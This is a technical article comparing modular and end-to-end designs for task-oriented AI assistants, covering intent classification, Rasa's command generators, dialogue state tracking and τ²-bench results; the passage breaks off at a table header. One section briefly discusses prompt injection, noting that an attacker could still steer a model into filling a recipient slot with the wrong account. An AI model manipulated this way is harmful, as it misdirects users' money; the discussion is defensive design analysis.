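# Building AI assistants from separate parts for understanding, conversation state, action and permissions

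## What an assistant does in one turn, and two ways to build it

An AI assistant is a program that talks with a person and carries out tasks for them, such as booking a flight or refunding an order. Most assistants today use a language model, a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text how writing continues, which lets it answer questions and follow instructions. The model's text can't change an airline's database by itself, so developers connect the model to outside functions. To use one, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names the function and supplies its inputs. Ordinary software then runs the function and returns the result. A tool call that looks up a booking only reads data, while one that cancels the booking is a write action because it changes something in the world.

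A developer can give the whole job to a single model or divide it among parts (called modules), each with one task and a defined input and output. Advocates of dividing the work argue that it makes an assistant easier to explain and control. It is less clear how much of that benefit comes from the division itself and how much from one or two checks that a developer could add to any assistant.

### One message, step by step

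Suppose an airline customer writes, "Cancel my Friday flight to Denver, I have insurance." The customer bought an economy ticket three weeks ago, and the booking record shows no insurance. The airline's written policy, meaning the operator's rules for what the assistant may do, forbids cancelling that fare without insurance.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) includes an airline policy with rules of this kind. If the customer has not yet flown any part of the trip, the assistant may cancel in four cases: the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is in business class, or the customer has insurance that covers the reason for cancelling. Only the fourth could apply to the Denver customer. According to the policy, the booking software does not check any of these conditions, so any cancellation the assistant sends will go through.

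The assistant first interprets the message. "Cancel" gives the request, "Friday" and "Denver" narrow down the flight, and the remark about insurance is the customer's claim about something the airline can look up. It then updates the conversation state, which records what the user wants, the details given and how far the task has got. Much of this state consists of slots, which are named fields such as destination or date. If a careless design writes "insurance: yes" into a slot, the record no longer distinguishes what the customer said from what the airline knows.

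The assistant then chooses an action. It cannot cancel yet, since the policy requires a user ID, a reservation number and a reason, so it asks for whatever is missing and looks up the booking. The state makes this choice possible. *A Desideratum for Conversational Agents* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a restaurant assistant that calls the reservation function only once the state holds a date, a time and a type of cuisine. After the lookup, the Denver assistant has a customer who claims to have insurance and a record that shows none. Before it sends a write action, something has to check that action against the written policy, which here does not allow the cancellation. The assistant therefore has nothing to carry out, and its reply should tell the customer why. Had the policy allowed the cancellation, the assistant would still have had to list the details and wait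 for an explicit yes.

Every assistant that handles this request properly has to do this work. Designs differ in whether a separate part handles each step and whether the steps produce anything a person can read.

### The pipeline and the model that replaced it

Dialogue research traditionally gave each step its own part. Qin, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end Task-oriented Dialogue*, describe four of them in a row: language understanding, state tracking, action selection and language generation. (The field's own name for action selection is "dialogue policy", which has nothing to do with an operator's written policy.)

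Maas (2025), in *Lecture 8* of a Stanford course on spoken language, shows what the parts pass to each other. From "Show me morning flights from Boston to SF on Tuesday", the understanding part extracts a domain (air travel), an intent (show flights) and slots for the two cities, the day and the time. The state tracker combines these results across messages. For example, a customer's request for direct round-trip flights from Baltimore to Seattle fills three slots, and the next message, with the dates, fills two more in the same record. Action selection uses the record to choose the next step, such as asking for the dates if they are missing. The generator turns that decision into a sentence, which older systems do by filling in a template.

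The simplest way to select actions is a state machine, a program that is always in one of a fixed set of stages, with coded rules for moving between them. In Maas's flight-booking example, the program asks for the departure city, the destination, the date and whether the trip is one-way, in that order, and books after a final confirmation. Such a program ignores or misreads anything that does not answer its current question, so it might ignore the Denver customer's remark about insurance. The number of stages also becomes unwieldy as the task grows. But a state machine can reliably block an uninsured customer from cancelling, whatever the customer says, if the only route to the cancellation stage runs through a stage that checks the insurance field in the booking record.

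With a separate function for each part, the chain that Qin and colleagues set out looks like this, where $H$ is the conversation so far, $K$ the database, $B$ the conversation state, $D$ the result of the lookup, $A$ the chosen action and $S$ the reply:

$$B = f_1(H), \quad D = f_2(B, K), \quad A = f_3(H, B, D), \quad S = f_4(H, B, D, A)$$

An end-to-end model replaces the chain with one function:

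$$S = f(H, K)$$

The model may still compute something that serves the same function as $B$ or $A$, but only as numbers inside the network, where nobody can look up an entry such as "insurance: yes".

Researchers had good reasons for giving up the readable steps. Qin and colleagues name two drawbacks of the pipeline. Developers train each part separately, so no part benefits from what another has learned. Errors also pass from one part to the next. If the understanding part turns Friday into Thursday, every later part works on the wrong flight.

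One design falls between these two, and sources label it differently. SimpleTOD (2020) trains a single language model to write the state, then the action, then the reply, as one continuous text. Qin and colleagues class it as modular because it still produces the intermediate steps. *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (2025) uses "fully end-to-end" for any system in which one network does all four jobs. Whether a design requires readable intermediate output matters more for explanation and control than how many networks it has. Here, an end-to-end model means a single model with no such requirement.

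In the current form of this design, the developer gives one large language model the written policy and a list of tools as part of its instructions. At each turn, the model either writes to the customer or makes a tool call. The tool call is readable, and software can inspect it before running it. The model may also write its reasoning first, but the design doesn't require it to record what it thought the customer meant, or to act on what it wrote.

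### Mixed designs

Many assistants now combine the two approaches. Maas recommends language models for understanding and generation, smaller specialised models for tracking the state, and structured output wherever the assistant touches outside software. The lecture also describes a revival of state machines, in which code defines a handful of stages and each stage has a language model with its own instructions. The code fixes the order of events, while the model handles the customer's wording. In spring 2025 Maas still called slot-filling systems the industrial state of the art, arguing that systems built on language models were not yet reliable or controllable enough. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the judgement needs fresh evidence.

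Either the developer or a language model can control how an assistant's separate parts are used. Many current systems consist of several agents, which are parts that run on their own and exchange messages, and are usually language models with instructions. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) separates patterns in which the developer fixes the number of model calls from those in which a language model determines it. The fixed patterns include a chain of prompts, each feeding the next, and a router that passes each message to a specialised worker. Only the fixed patterns resemble the old pipeline. When a central agent plans the work and directs the others, the model determines how many calls the task takes, and the developer cannot list the possible sequences in advance.

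Some tasks are also easier to divide than others. *Position: Avoid Overstretching LLMs for every Enterprise Task* (2026) argues for using small language models at the edges of a system and ordinary code to apply pricing rules, run validation checks and enforce constraints. It predicts that this arrangement will fail where planning depends on implicit abstraction or on reasoning over a long-running state. The airline policy involves both kinds of work. One line of code can check whether the booking record shows insurance, but not whether the insurance covers a customer who wants to stay home with a sick parent, because the policy says only "health or weather reasons".

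### Two claims, and how to test them

There are two arguments for separate parts. The first is that they make errors easier to explain. According to *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of spoken assistants, an explicit state lets developers tell a wrong state update from a poor choice of action or a failed service call. If the airline's assistant did cancel the Denver flight, it may have misread the message, stored the customer's claim as a fact, ignored the lookup or skipped the policy. Each of these errors needs a different fix, even though the customer sees the same cancelled flight.

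Explainability is how far a person can find out why the assistant did something, from records that reflect the real cause. The usual record is a trace, the stored sequence of messages, state changes, checks and tool calls. One test is to plant a fault, such as a state tracker that copies customers' claims into the field for verified insurance, and count how often engineers who see only the traces find it. Another is to edit a record and run the assistant again from that point. If changing "insurance: no" to "insurance: yes" never affects what the assistant does, that entry did not cause its behaviour.

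The second claim concerns control. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) briefly states that separating language understanding from specialised tools, with structured interfaces that people can audit, improves governance. In *Dialogue Systems Engineering*, Nakano, Takeuchi and colleagues (2025) observe that each part of a pipeline does one job and exchanges little with the rest, so developers can replace one without rebuilding the others. They add that researchers seldom assess designs over a system's whole life, from specification to maintenance, which leaves much of this argument resting on principle rather than evidence. Control may also limit how powerfully and flexibly an assistant can reason. *Factored Reasoning with Inner Speech and Persistent Memory for Evidence-Grounded Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) finds a recurring tension between such reasoning and control in work on robot assistants. By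 control it means a bounded state, intermediate decisions that someone can verify, and faithful communication with the person.

Controllability is how far an operator can change or forbid a behaviour and know that the change holds. To test it, the airline could introduce the insurance rule and run many conversations, including some with customers who insist, lie or phrase things oddly. It would count the forbidden cancellations the assistant makes. It would also count the permitted ones it now refuses, because a useless assistant could obey the rule by refusing every cancellation.

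Knowing that an assistant will follow a rule takes more than a good test score. A thousand independent conversations without a violation are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a violation in about one conversation in 330. A gate is ordinary code that allows or rejects a proposed tool call before it runs. If every cancellation has to pass through the gate, and the gate reads the booking record correctly, the rule holds even in conversations that nobody has tested. But the gate would not show why the model proposed a cancellation, and a perfect trace of that decision would not have stopped it. An assistant can enforce the rule without being able to explain the model's proposals, or the reverse, so the evidence for each property needs separate treatment.

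### τ²-bench and its scores

In *Multi-Level Testing of Conversational AI Systems*, Masserini (2026) points out that a test of an assistant has to cover its actions and the changes in its internal state as well as its replies. τ²-bench, a benchmark built by Barres and colleagues, partly does this by scoring what happens to a database. Most of the benchmark's developers work at Sierra, which builds customer-service agents.

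The 2025 version covers retail, airline and telecom support. In the airline domain, the assistant has a written policy, a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, six tools for reading the database and six for writing to it. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the assistant can't see and has to learn about through conversation. One customer wants the same flight as on May 10, with an extra passenger, but will drop the passenger if the price exceeds $500. In the telecom domain, the customer also has tools, such as a switch for airplane mode on a simulated phone, and the assistant must talk the customer through using them.

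According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), success in airline and retail tasks requires that the final database be correct and that the customer receive any essential information. A Denver task would therefore fail if the assistant changed the reservation, however courteous the conversation was. The score misses some violations, because an assistant that made a legitimate cancellation without first getting the customer's explicit yes would still leave the database correct. It also barely measures explainability, since it records the outcome and not the assistant's reasons.

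The tasks contain mistakes. Barres and colleagues had people review 100 airline conversations and found that the simulated customer made errors in 47 of them, including 13 where the errors made the task impossible. The airline tasks come from an earlier benchmark, τ-bench, and a cleaned version described on Princeton University's *Benchmark* page keeps only 26 of the original 50. Some of the discarded answer keys cancelled flights that the policy forbids cancelling, so an assistant that correctly refused a request like the Denver one could have lost the point. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* introduced corrections to all three domains in March 2026, so small differences between older scores deserve little weight.

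Barres and colleagues report results as pass^k, the share of tasks that an assistant completes in all of $k$ independent attempts. Pass^1 is the ordinary success rate. If an assistant has an 80% chance of completing each task, its pass^4 is $0.8^4$, or about 41%. If it always completes the same four fifths of the tasks and always fails the rest, its pass^1 and pass^4 are both 80%. The difference matters to an operator because a developer can find and fix the second assistant's consistent faults, whereas the first may refuse the Denver customer on Monday and cancel the flight on Tuesday.

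In June 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had a pass^1 of 74% in retail, 56% in airline and 34% in telecom. By 2026, according to Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge*, leading models routinely scored above 80% in all three. Sierra then added a harder banking domain, in which the assistant must find the relevant rules among 698 documents. GPT-5.5 had a single-attempt success rate of 37.4% there and completed 20.6% of the tasks on all four attempts. If every task had been equally uncertain, it would have completed only about 2% of them four times in a row, so it must handle a good share of the tasks dependably. The remaining 16.8 points of its single-attempt rate come from tasks that it completed at most three times in four. At least 22% of the tasks must therefore have succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, with the same customer and the same rules.

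## Understanding: turning a message into commands

### A fixed list of intents

In the older method, the developer writes a list of intents, which are labels for the things a user might want, and trains a model called a classifier to assign each message to one of them. The understanding part also extracts entities, meaning the names, dates and amounts in the message. *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "I need a taxi to the station", which gets the intent "book taxi" and a destination entity, "station". The rest of the program uses only the intent and the entities.

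Bocklisch and colleagues work at Rasa, which makes software for building assistants and used this method in its earlier product. They report that developers lose track of intents when the list grows to several hundred, and that adding a new one can change how the classifier sorts old messages, which breaks code that expected the old labels. Customers also tend to describe situations rather than tasks, so "I lost my wallet" could be a request to block a card or to replace one. The classifier usually gives a message the same intent whatever came before it. A "yes" gets the label "affirm", and other code has to work out what the customer agreed to. Developers could give the classifier the earlier conversation, but few have done so.

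A single label also can't represent two requests. *TESS* (Aksar, Rizk and Chakraborti, 2023) discusses the message "Book me a hotel and flight from Boston to New York for this weekend". The message contains one intent if a single part of the assistant books both the hotel and the flight, and two if separate parts do. The correct label therefore depends on both what the customer said and how developers divided up the assistant.

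Language models can sort messages by intent without any training examples, but smaller models still make many mistakes when the list of intents is long. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, tested 41 models with up to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). On a test with 7 intents, 32 of the models got more than 80% of messages right. None did on a banking test with 77 intents. The length of the list explains only part of the difficulty, since the models averaged 47% on a list of 150 intents and only 38% on a mattress shop's list of 20. Overlapping labels also cause errors. On a voice-assistant test, the most common error for 21 of the 41 models was to label a request to play music as a question about music. Larger models would presumably score higher, but the labels would still overlap.

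*Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (2024) found that as the list of possible intents grew, language models became worse at choosing the right one, and their ability to notice that a message matched none of them declined even more. In *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025), narrowing the list first raised overall accuracy by between 8% and 12% for two models. *REIC* (2025) describes a customer-service operation that sorts messages into around a thousand intents, working in stages from general to specific so that each classifier handles fewer than 50.

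### Commands instead of labels

In Rasa's newer system, a language model translates each message into commands. The developer first writes every task as a flow, a coded list of steps. The flow for a money transfer collects a recipient and an amount, then starts the transfer. It doesn't specify how a customer might phrase the request.

According to Bocklisch and colleagues, each turn has four steps:

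1. The model reads the conversation so far, the available flows with their slots, and the current state, including any slot the assistant has just asked about. It writes a short series of commands, usually one to three.
2. Ordinary code validates the commands and updates the conversation state.
3. If the customer has corrected something, changed the subject or asked to stop, the code adds a ready-made routine for that situation.
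4. The code runs the current flow until it needs more information from the customer.

The 2024 version had seven commands. StartFlow begins a task, CancelFlow abandons one, SetSlot fills in a field and Clarify asks which of several tasks the customer means. The other three pass the conversation to small talk, a knowledge base or a person. "I want to transfer $55 to John" becomes:

```
StartFlow(transfer_money)
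SetSlot(recipient, John)
SetSlot(amount, 55)
```

Suppose the customer then writes, "Actually I meant $45. Also what's my balance?" An intent classifier would have to choose between the correction and the new request. The model outputs commands for both, `SetSlot(amount, 45)` and `StartFlow(check_balance)`, and the code can return to the transfer after giving the balance.

The model uses context to interpret short messages. In another of the paper's examples, the assistant asks whether the customer is travelling in economy class, the customer answers "sadly", and the model writes `SetSlot(economy_class, true)`. It has to infer the yes from the question and from how people usually feel about economy class. If a bank customer writes only "card", the model uses Clarify to offer freezing, unfreezing or cancelling a card. When the customer answers "cancel", it starts the card-cancelling flow,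 although the same word could mean "stop" elsewhere in the conversation.

### How well it worked

Bocklisch and colleagues built an assistant for a travel-rewards bank account twice, once with commands and GPT-4 and once with Rasa's intent method. They ran both through 71 scripted conversations, averaging 7.8 turns each. The command version passed 68 and the intent version 34. In the largest group of tests, the command version passed all 24 conversations and the intent version passed 22. On the other 47, the command version passed 44 and the intent version 12. The command version also took fewer lines of code and data, 1,169 against 1,713.

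The same company built both versions, using the test conversations as a guide. The tests vary what customers do but not how they phrase it, as the paper acknowledges. The two versions also differ in several ways at once, because the command version had a powerful language model, the whole conversation to read, and ready-made routines for corrections and interruptions. Giving the intent version similar routines might have closed some of the gap. GPT-4 might also have done well as an end-to-end model with the same tools, but the paper does not test that. The results are a good argument for replacing the intent classifier, but they don't show that an assistant benefits from having one part interpret the message and another carry out the task.

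### Changes since 2024

Rasa has since put its intent-based open-source product into maintenance mode. It has kept the command design but rewritten the command language. Rasa's current documentation, *LLM Command Generators*, lists the StartFlow notation as deprecated, and the model now writes phrases such as `start flow transfer_money`. One version of the language uses a single command, `search and reply`, for both small talk and knowledge questions. Other commands continue or restart a sub-agent, a separate agent that handles part of a flow. The command set restricts the model that interprets the message but not the sub-agent, which needs its own limits.

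One of the original aims was to let developers change models without rewriting their tasks. The flows carry over to a new model, but the instructions around them may not, and Rasa now supplies different versions of those instructions for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and several Claude models. Rasa has also trained a small model that can output only commands, but its *Model Card for Command Generator* gives no test results. Developers can still run an intent classifier alongside the language model to save time and money. If the two disagree about which task to start or how to fill a slot, Rasa gives priority to the classifier.

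Long task lists remain a problem, so the system first retrieves the flows whose descriptions best match the conversation, up to 20 by default, and adds any already in progress. Bocklisch and colleagues report that a shortlist of 20 always contained the correct flow in their experiments. But the test assistant they describe had only 14 flows, which would all fit on the shortlist, so the result may be weak evidence for an assistant with hundreds.

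### What a small command set prevents

The model's output can only start an existing flow, fill an existing slot, or issue one of the few other commands on the list. Code can reject a request to start a flow that doesn't exist, or an amount that isn't a number. The model also can't delete or rewrite a flow in progress. Bocklisch and colleagues conclude that these limits prevent malicious users from overriding the business logic through prompt injection, which means writing text that tricks a model into following the attacker's instructions.

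That conclusion holds for the steps of a flow but not for the values that go into them. If an attacker gets the model to put the wrong account in the recipient slot, every step can run as written and the money still goes to the wrong place. The worst outcome is the most harm the available flows can do with any values they accept, and that depends heavily on how carefully the developer wrote the flows.

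The fixed format also makes understanding easy to test separately. Rasa's *dialogue understanding* page describes test cases that pair a conversation with the correct commands after each customer message. A developer can run these tests without moving any money to see how often the model misreads customers. An end-to-end model has no intermediate output to check unless the developer adds one.

The Denver customer's message, "Cancel my Friday flight to Denver, I have insurance", might become:

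```
StartFlow(cancel_flight)
SetSlot(destination, Denver)
SetSlot(date, Friday)
SetSlot(has_insurance, true)
```

All four commands are valid, but the last one stores the customer's claim as if it were a fact. Rasa instructs GPT-5.2 not to validate the values customers give, because later code will do that. If the airline's developer forgets that check and the flow relies on `has_insurance`, the airline will cancel a ticket in violation of its policy.

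The developer could call the slot `claims_insurance` and have the flow read the booking record instead. Leaving the slot out would also prevent the claim from affecting the decision, but the commands would no longer include the customer's remark. The assistant might then correctly refuse the cancellation without addressing the insurance the customer believes they have.

### Valid commands with the wrong meaning

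Code can check that a command is well formed, but it usually can't tell whether the command matches what the customer meant. *LUCID* (Stacey, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) used language models to generate 4,277 conversations that include difficult replies. Some customers are sarcastic, and others answer a different question from the one the assistant asked. Sometimes the assistant overhears a remark meant for someone else, or the speech recogniser cuts a sentence short. An assistant that treats these as ordinary answers can fill a slot with a wrong value that looks normal.

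The largest model that Stacey and colleagues trained on this data chose the right intent 98.7% of the time, but got the whole recorded state right only 69.0% of the time (a measure called joint goal accuracy). For intents absent from its training, the figures were 98.8% and 45.7%. These were small models by current standards, and a leading model would probably do much better. Still, the gap suggests that developers should worry more about capturing the details of a request than about identifying its task.

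A slot's definition can also cause part of the customer's meaning to be lost. Rasa gives the example of a flow for sending US dollars, where the model is told to extract only the number and ignore the currency. If a customer asks to send 50 euros, the model should write an amount of 50, and the flow will treat it as dollars, even though the model followed its instructions and the value has the right type. The customer might catch the mistake if the flow asks for confirmation and names the currency. For slots with a fixed list of values, the model writes "other" when nothing matches, which at least shows that something is missing.

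### Looser and richer interfaces

A developer can avoid some of this loss by letting the model describe each message in its own words. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes a toolkit from Nvidia that does this. The model summarises each message as a short phrase in ordinary language, called a canonical form. The developer supplies example phrases, and the toolkit shows the model the ones most similar to the new message, but the model may write a phrase that isn't among them. If the phrase matches a flow, the code takes the next step from that flow. If it doesn't, the language model decides what to do next and then writes the reply.

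This lets an assistant handle requests that its developer never planned for. In the paper's example, an assistant with a flow for booking bus tickets should be able to improvise a similar one for flights. But the assistant can also miss a rule contained in an existing flow. The model might summarise the Denver message as "ask to cancel insured flight" when the developer's flow expects "ask to cancel flight". If the toolkit fails to match the two phrases, it skips any insurance check in that flow. Rebedea and colleagues ran into the matching problem in a test with 231 banking messages and 77 intents. GPT-3.5 Turbo's phrases varied so much that the researchers recommend that toolkit users match phrases by similarity for models like it, rather than require identical wording. They also advise against relying on the toolkit alone for safety.

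A more ambitious approach has the model write a small program for each message. Andreas, Bufe and colleagues (2020), in *Task-Oriented Dialogue as Dataflow Synthesis*, developed it at Microsoft. "When is the next retreat?" becomes a program that searches the calendar for a future event called "retreat" and returns its start time. The system stores the steps and results as a graph, which later programs can reuse. If the user then asks, "What day of the week is that?", the new program is:

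```
dayOfWeek(refer())
```

The `refer` operation searches the graph for what "that" most likely refers to. The `revise` operation handles follow-ups such as "What about in 2021?" by copying the earlier computation with a new date. When a program fails, the assistant uses the error to ask the user a question. For example, it tells a user who asks about February 30 that there is no such date, and treats their answer as another revision.

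With these two operations, a neural network of the time wrote exactly the right program for 66.5% of test messages, compared with 60.6% without them. The people labelling the data didn't always agree on the right program either, and reviewers left only 75% of the test programs unchanged. Andreas and colleagues examined 100 of the network's errors and found that in 21 of them, the program left out part of what the user had asked for. A program that omits a search condition can run without error and return the wrong meeting, so a richer language does not prevent valid output with the wrong meaning.

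It also takes more work to build. The system had 338 function and argument names, compared with 35 for a well-known set of slot-filling conversations converted to the same format. *Simplifying Dataflow Dialogue Design* (2022) estimates that labelling the training conversations took thousands of hours. Current models can write code from instructions and a few examples, so the labelling work probably matters less now.

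Dataflow programs have one advantage over Rasa's commands for explaining what the assistant did. If a customer says "send him $50", Bocklisch and colleagues have the language model work out who "him" is, and the trace records only that the recipient is John. A dataflow trace would also include the search that `refer` carried out and what it found. If John was the wrong recipient, an engineer could see whether the model specified the wrong kind of thing to search for or the search picked the wrong person.

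### When the message does not fit

An intent classifier gives each prediction a confidence score, and Rasa's older system can ask the customer to rephrase when the score falls below a threshold. Commands in the newer system have no score, so it relies on the model to detect when it is uncertain and write a clarification command, which by default offers the customer up to three tasks to choose from.

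But the command accepts only the names of flows. The assistant can use it to ask whether "card" means freezing or cancelling a card, but not whether "50" means euros or dollars, or which Friday the customer means. The developer has to anticipate those questions and build them into the flow, for instance as a final confirmation.

Requests that no flow covers are harder, because the model may not recognise them. Rasa prompts the model to start a flow when it is unclear whether to do that or answer a question. Someone who only wants to know whether insurance covers a sick parent could therefore end up in the cancellation flow. The GPT-5.2 version of the prompt adds a rule against starting flows for requests that only seek information. Long messages can also be a problem. Bocklisch and colleagues note that customers often open with them, but by default Rasa currently treats any message over 420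 characters as an internal error.

If clarification fails, the assistant can hand the conversation to a person. The 2024 command list included a handover command, but the current lists do not. Rasa still has a handover routine, but by default it only tells the customer that the assistant can't help, so the developer has to connect it to staff. The developer also has to decide when to use it, because the system will otherwise keep asking for clarification indefinitely. Microsoft's *Customize the bot behavior when no intent is triggered* describes a default in which the assistant asks twice and then brings in a live agent. Whoever takes over needs the full conversation as well as the slots, since the word "euros" may appear only in the conversation.

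## Conversation state: an explicit record or the model's memory

An assistant can maintain a record of the conversation state outside the language model, which researchers call dialogue state tracking, or it can have the model work out the state from the transcript at every turn. Developers can read, test and correct an explicit record, but a bad record can mislead an assistant that would have done better with the transcript alone.

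### Tables, stacks and probabilities

The most common record is a table of slots and their values. Much of the research uses MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which one person plays a tourist and another plays the assistant. *Mismatch between Multi-turn Dialogue and its Evaluation Metric in Dialogue State Tracking* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) examines a version with 30 slots for hotels, restaurants, trains, taxis and attractions. After each message, the table should hold every value that still applies, including those from earlier messages. If a tourist asks for a cheap hotel in the north and then says "actually, the centre", the price stays "cheap" and the area changes from "north" to "centre".

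A table of this kind doesn't show which task to resume after an interruption. The system that Bocklisch and colleagues describe therefore keeps a stack of unfinished tasks, with the most recent on top. When a customer asks for their balance during a transfer, the code adds the balance task to the stack and removes it once it has run, so the transfer is on top again. The stack records only the progress of each task, and the model rereads the transcript for everything else.

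Neither form has room for doubt about what the user said, which matters a great deal in speech. Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013), in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, put the error rate of the speech recognisers of the time at 15% to 30% of words in many real settings, such as cars and public places. They review systems that store a probability for every state the user might be in, and update all the probabilities after each message:

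$$b'(s') = \eta \, P(o \mid s', a) \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

Here $s$ is a possible state before the message, such as "the user wants to fly to Austin", and $b(s)$ is the probability the assistant gave it. The assistant's last action is $a$, such as asking "Which city?". $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the user's state has changed from $s$ to $s'$ since then, which allows for a change of mind, and the sum covers every possible $s$. The observation $o$ is the output of the speech recogniser and the understanding part, and $P(o \mid s', a)$ is the probability of that output if $s'$ is the true state. The new probability of $s'$ is $b'(s')$, and $\eta$ rescales the new probabilities so that they add up to 1.

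Suppose a caller on a bad line wants either Austin or Boston, and the assistant starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. The caller's goal doesn't change, so the sum returns the old probability. The recogniser's report would occur with probability 0.7 if the caller wanted Austin and 0.3 if they wanted Boston. Multiplying gives $0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.35$ for Austin and $0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.15$ for Boston, which rescale to 0.70 and 0.30. The assistant asks again and gets the same evidence. Now the products are $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$ and $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$, and the probability of Austin rises to $0.49 / 0.58$, or about 0.84.

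A table that stored only the best guess would contain "Austin" after either message. Storing probabilities lets the assistant book when the probability is high and ask again when it is low. It also makes a mistake easier to undo, because a third report favouring Boston by the same margin would bring Austin back down to 0.70. But the calculation treats the two reports as independent. If the recogniser always transcribes this caller's "Boston" as "Austin", the second report adds no information and 0.84 is too high.

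The full update is also impractical because, according to Young and colleagues, even a moderately sized system can have more than ten billion possible states. Developers have approximated it by following only the few most likely interpretations or by tracking slots more or less separately. The second method loses connections between slots, such as the fact that most restaurants are in the centre of town. Both methods need a measure of how reliable each interpretation is, and Rasa's commands don't include one.

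### Scoring a record

The standard measure is joint goal accuracy, which Stacey and colleagues used for their models. For a conversation of $N$ turns, with $\hat{B}_t$ the predicted record and $B_t$ the correct one at turn $t$, it is the share of turns at which the two match exactly:

$$\text{JGA} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{B}_t = B_t]$$

The term in the sum is 1 for a perfect match and 0 otherwise. *Beyond More Context* (2025) still used this measure as its main one.

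Because the record accumulates, one early mistake can make it wrong at every later turn. A tracker that gets the area wrong in the second of five messages, never corrects it, and does everything else perfectly scores 20% on joint goal accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that one tracker had the wrong record at the end of 642 of 999 test conversations, and that its first mistake usually came near the beginning. They contrast joint goal accuracy with slot accuracy, which gives credit for each of the 30 slots separately, including those that are correctly empty. If a user has mentioned only one detail and the tracker misses it, slot accuracy is still 29 out of 30. Ten trackers that scored between 47% and 61% on joint goal accuracy all scored about 97% on slot accuracy.

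The stricter measure is more useful for an assistant that acts on the record, since one wrong slot is enough to book the wrong hotel. But it can score a tracker unfairly. *Towards Fair Evaluation of Dialogue State Tracking* (2022) points out that when annotators mislabel a turn, the tracker will probably be marked wrong for the rest of the conversation too.

### What a model retains without a record

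A model that goes straight from the transcript to a tool call produces no table to score. In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) looked for the conversation state inside eight such models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral and OLMo 2 families, with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. The conversations came from MultiWOZ and the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset, which covers 45 services.

Their main tool was a readout, a simple classifier that takes the numbers inside the network at one position in the text and predicts a fact about the conversation, such as whether the user has specified a price. They were most interested in the last position before the model writes its database query. At that position, the readouts predicted fairly well which slots the user had filled, with F1 scores between 0.75 and 0.81 on MultiWOZ. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and invented slots.

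The readouts mostly failed to find the values themselves just before the model acted. Dokme and Heck tested the readouts at two positions in each of 3,255 cases where a value had come up exactly three turns earlier. Depending on the model, the readouts identified the value 96.1% to 99.3% of the time at the words where it had appeared, but only 18.2% to 31.3% of the time just before the model acted.

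The values were still available to the models, because a language model can draw on any earlier part of the text as it writes, through a mechanism called attention. When Dokme and Heck supplied the name of the slot, as if the model had begun to write that part of the query, the readouts recovered the value at that point in 62% to 94% of cases. The models seem to retrieve each value when it is needed, and to store something more like a list of which details matter.

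Fetching becomes harder when users change their minds, because the old value is still in the transcript. In 304 such changes, the readouts could recover both the old and the new value at the places where they appeared, with 87% to 94% accuracy. But just before the model acted, a readout choosing which of the two was current was right only 48% to 58% of the time, close to chance. Larger models could still distinguish the current value to some extent. In a test with pairs of conversations that differed only in a final cue, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model chose the right value in both conversations 2.7% of the time, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model did so 72.1% of the time.

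A readable value might still have no effect on what the model does, so Dokme and Heck tested this by blocking the model's attention to the words that introduced the value. Accuracy in choosing that value fell from 47–61% to 20–24%, while blocking other passages of the same length changed almost nothing. They also built 214 pairs of conversations in which the last message either kept an earlier value or replaced it. Hiding the earlier mention reduced the model's preference for that value by an average of 14.7 units on a logarithmic scale when the value was current, and by 6.3 when the user had replaced it, so a replaced value still has considerable influence. Four turns after a change, four of the eight models depended more on the original mention of the old value than on the original mention of the new one, although by then they could also have picked up the new value from later text.

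### How details drop out of a query

Dokme and Heck then let models run whole conversations with a simulated user and sorted the details missing from the models' queries into three kinds of failure. For example, a user might ask for a restaurant in the north and then change that to the centre, but the model's query leaves out the area.

- In a structure failure, the readout finds no sign that the area matters.
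- In a binding failure, the area registers as active, but when the researchers supply the slot's name, the model prefers "north" to "centre".
- In a deployment failure, the area registers as active and the model doesn't prefer a wrong value, yet the query omits it.

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model left out 687 details. Of these, 230 were structure failures, 38 were binding failures and 197 were deployment failures, and the researchers couldn't clearly assign the other 222. As a simple repair, they added only the missing slot's name to the query and let the model fill in the value. This fixed 93% of the deployment failures, 48% of the structure failures and 13% of the binding failures. The order was the same for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but the rates were much lower (49%, 13% and 4%). Some agreement between the diagnosis and the repair results is to be expected, because both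 involve supplying the slot's name.

The models sometimes used a value that had since been replaced instead of omitting the detail. Hiding the outdated mention corrected 17 of 28 such errors for Qwen and 47 of 121 for Llama. An assistant couldn't use this method directly, because the researchers already knew which mention was outdated.

### Correcting the query instead of rebuilding the state

These results suggested a way to improve a query without first writing out the whole conversation state. Dokme and Heck's controller starts from the model's own query and works as follows:

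1. A readout estimates the probability that the user has specified each slot.
2. Code proposes adding a missing slot if its probability is above 70%, and removing one from the query if its probability is below 50%.
3. The code takes the value of an added slot from the user's latest explicit statement. It replaces an existing value only if a newer message gives a different one in words that signal a change.
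4. The code keeps any detail that the user's words still support, and rejects edits that would produce an invalid query.

They tested it on five of the models, with 1,000 simulated users each looking for a hotel, restaurant or attraction. For comparison, they had the same models write a complete record before each query and trained a small separate state tracker on the same decisions as the controller's readout.

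| Method | Queries exactly right | Tasks completed | Correct queries left correct |
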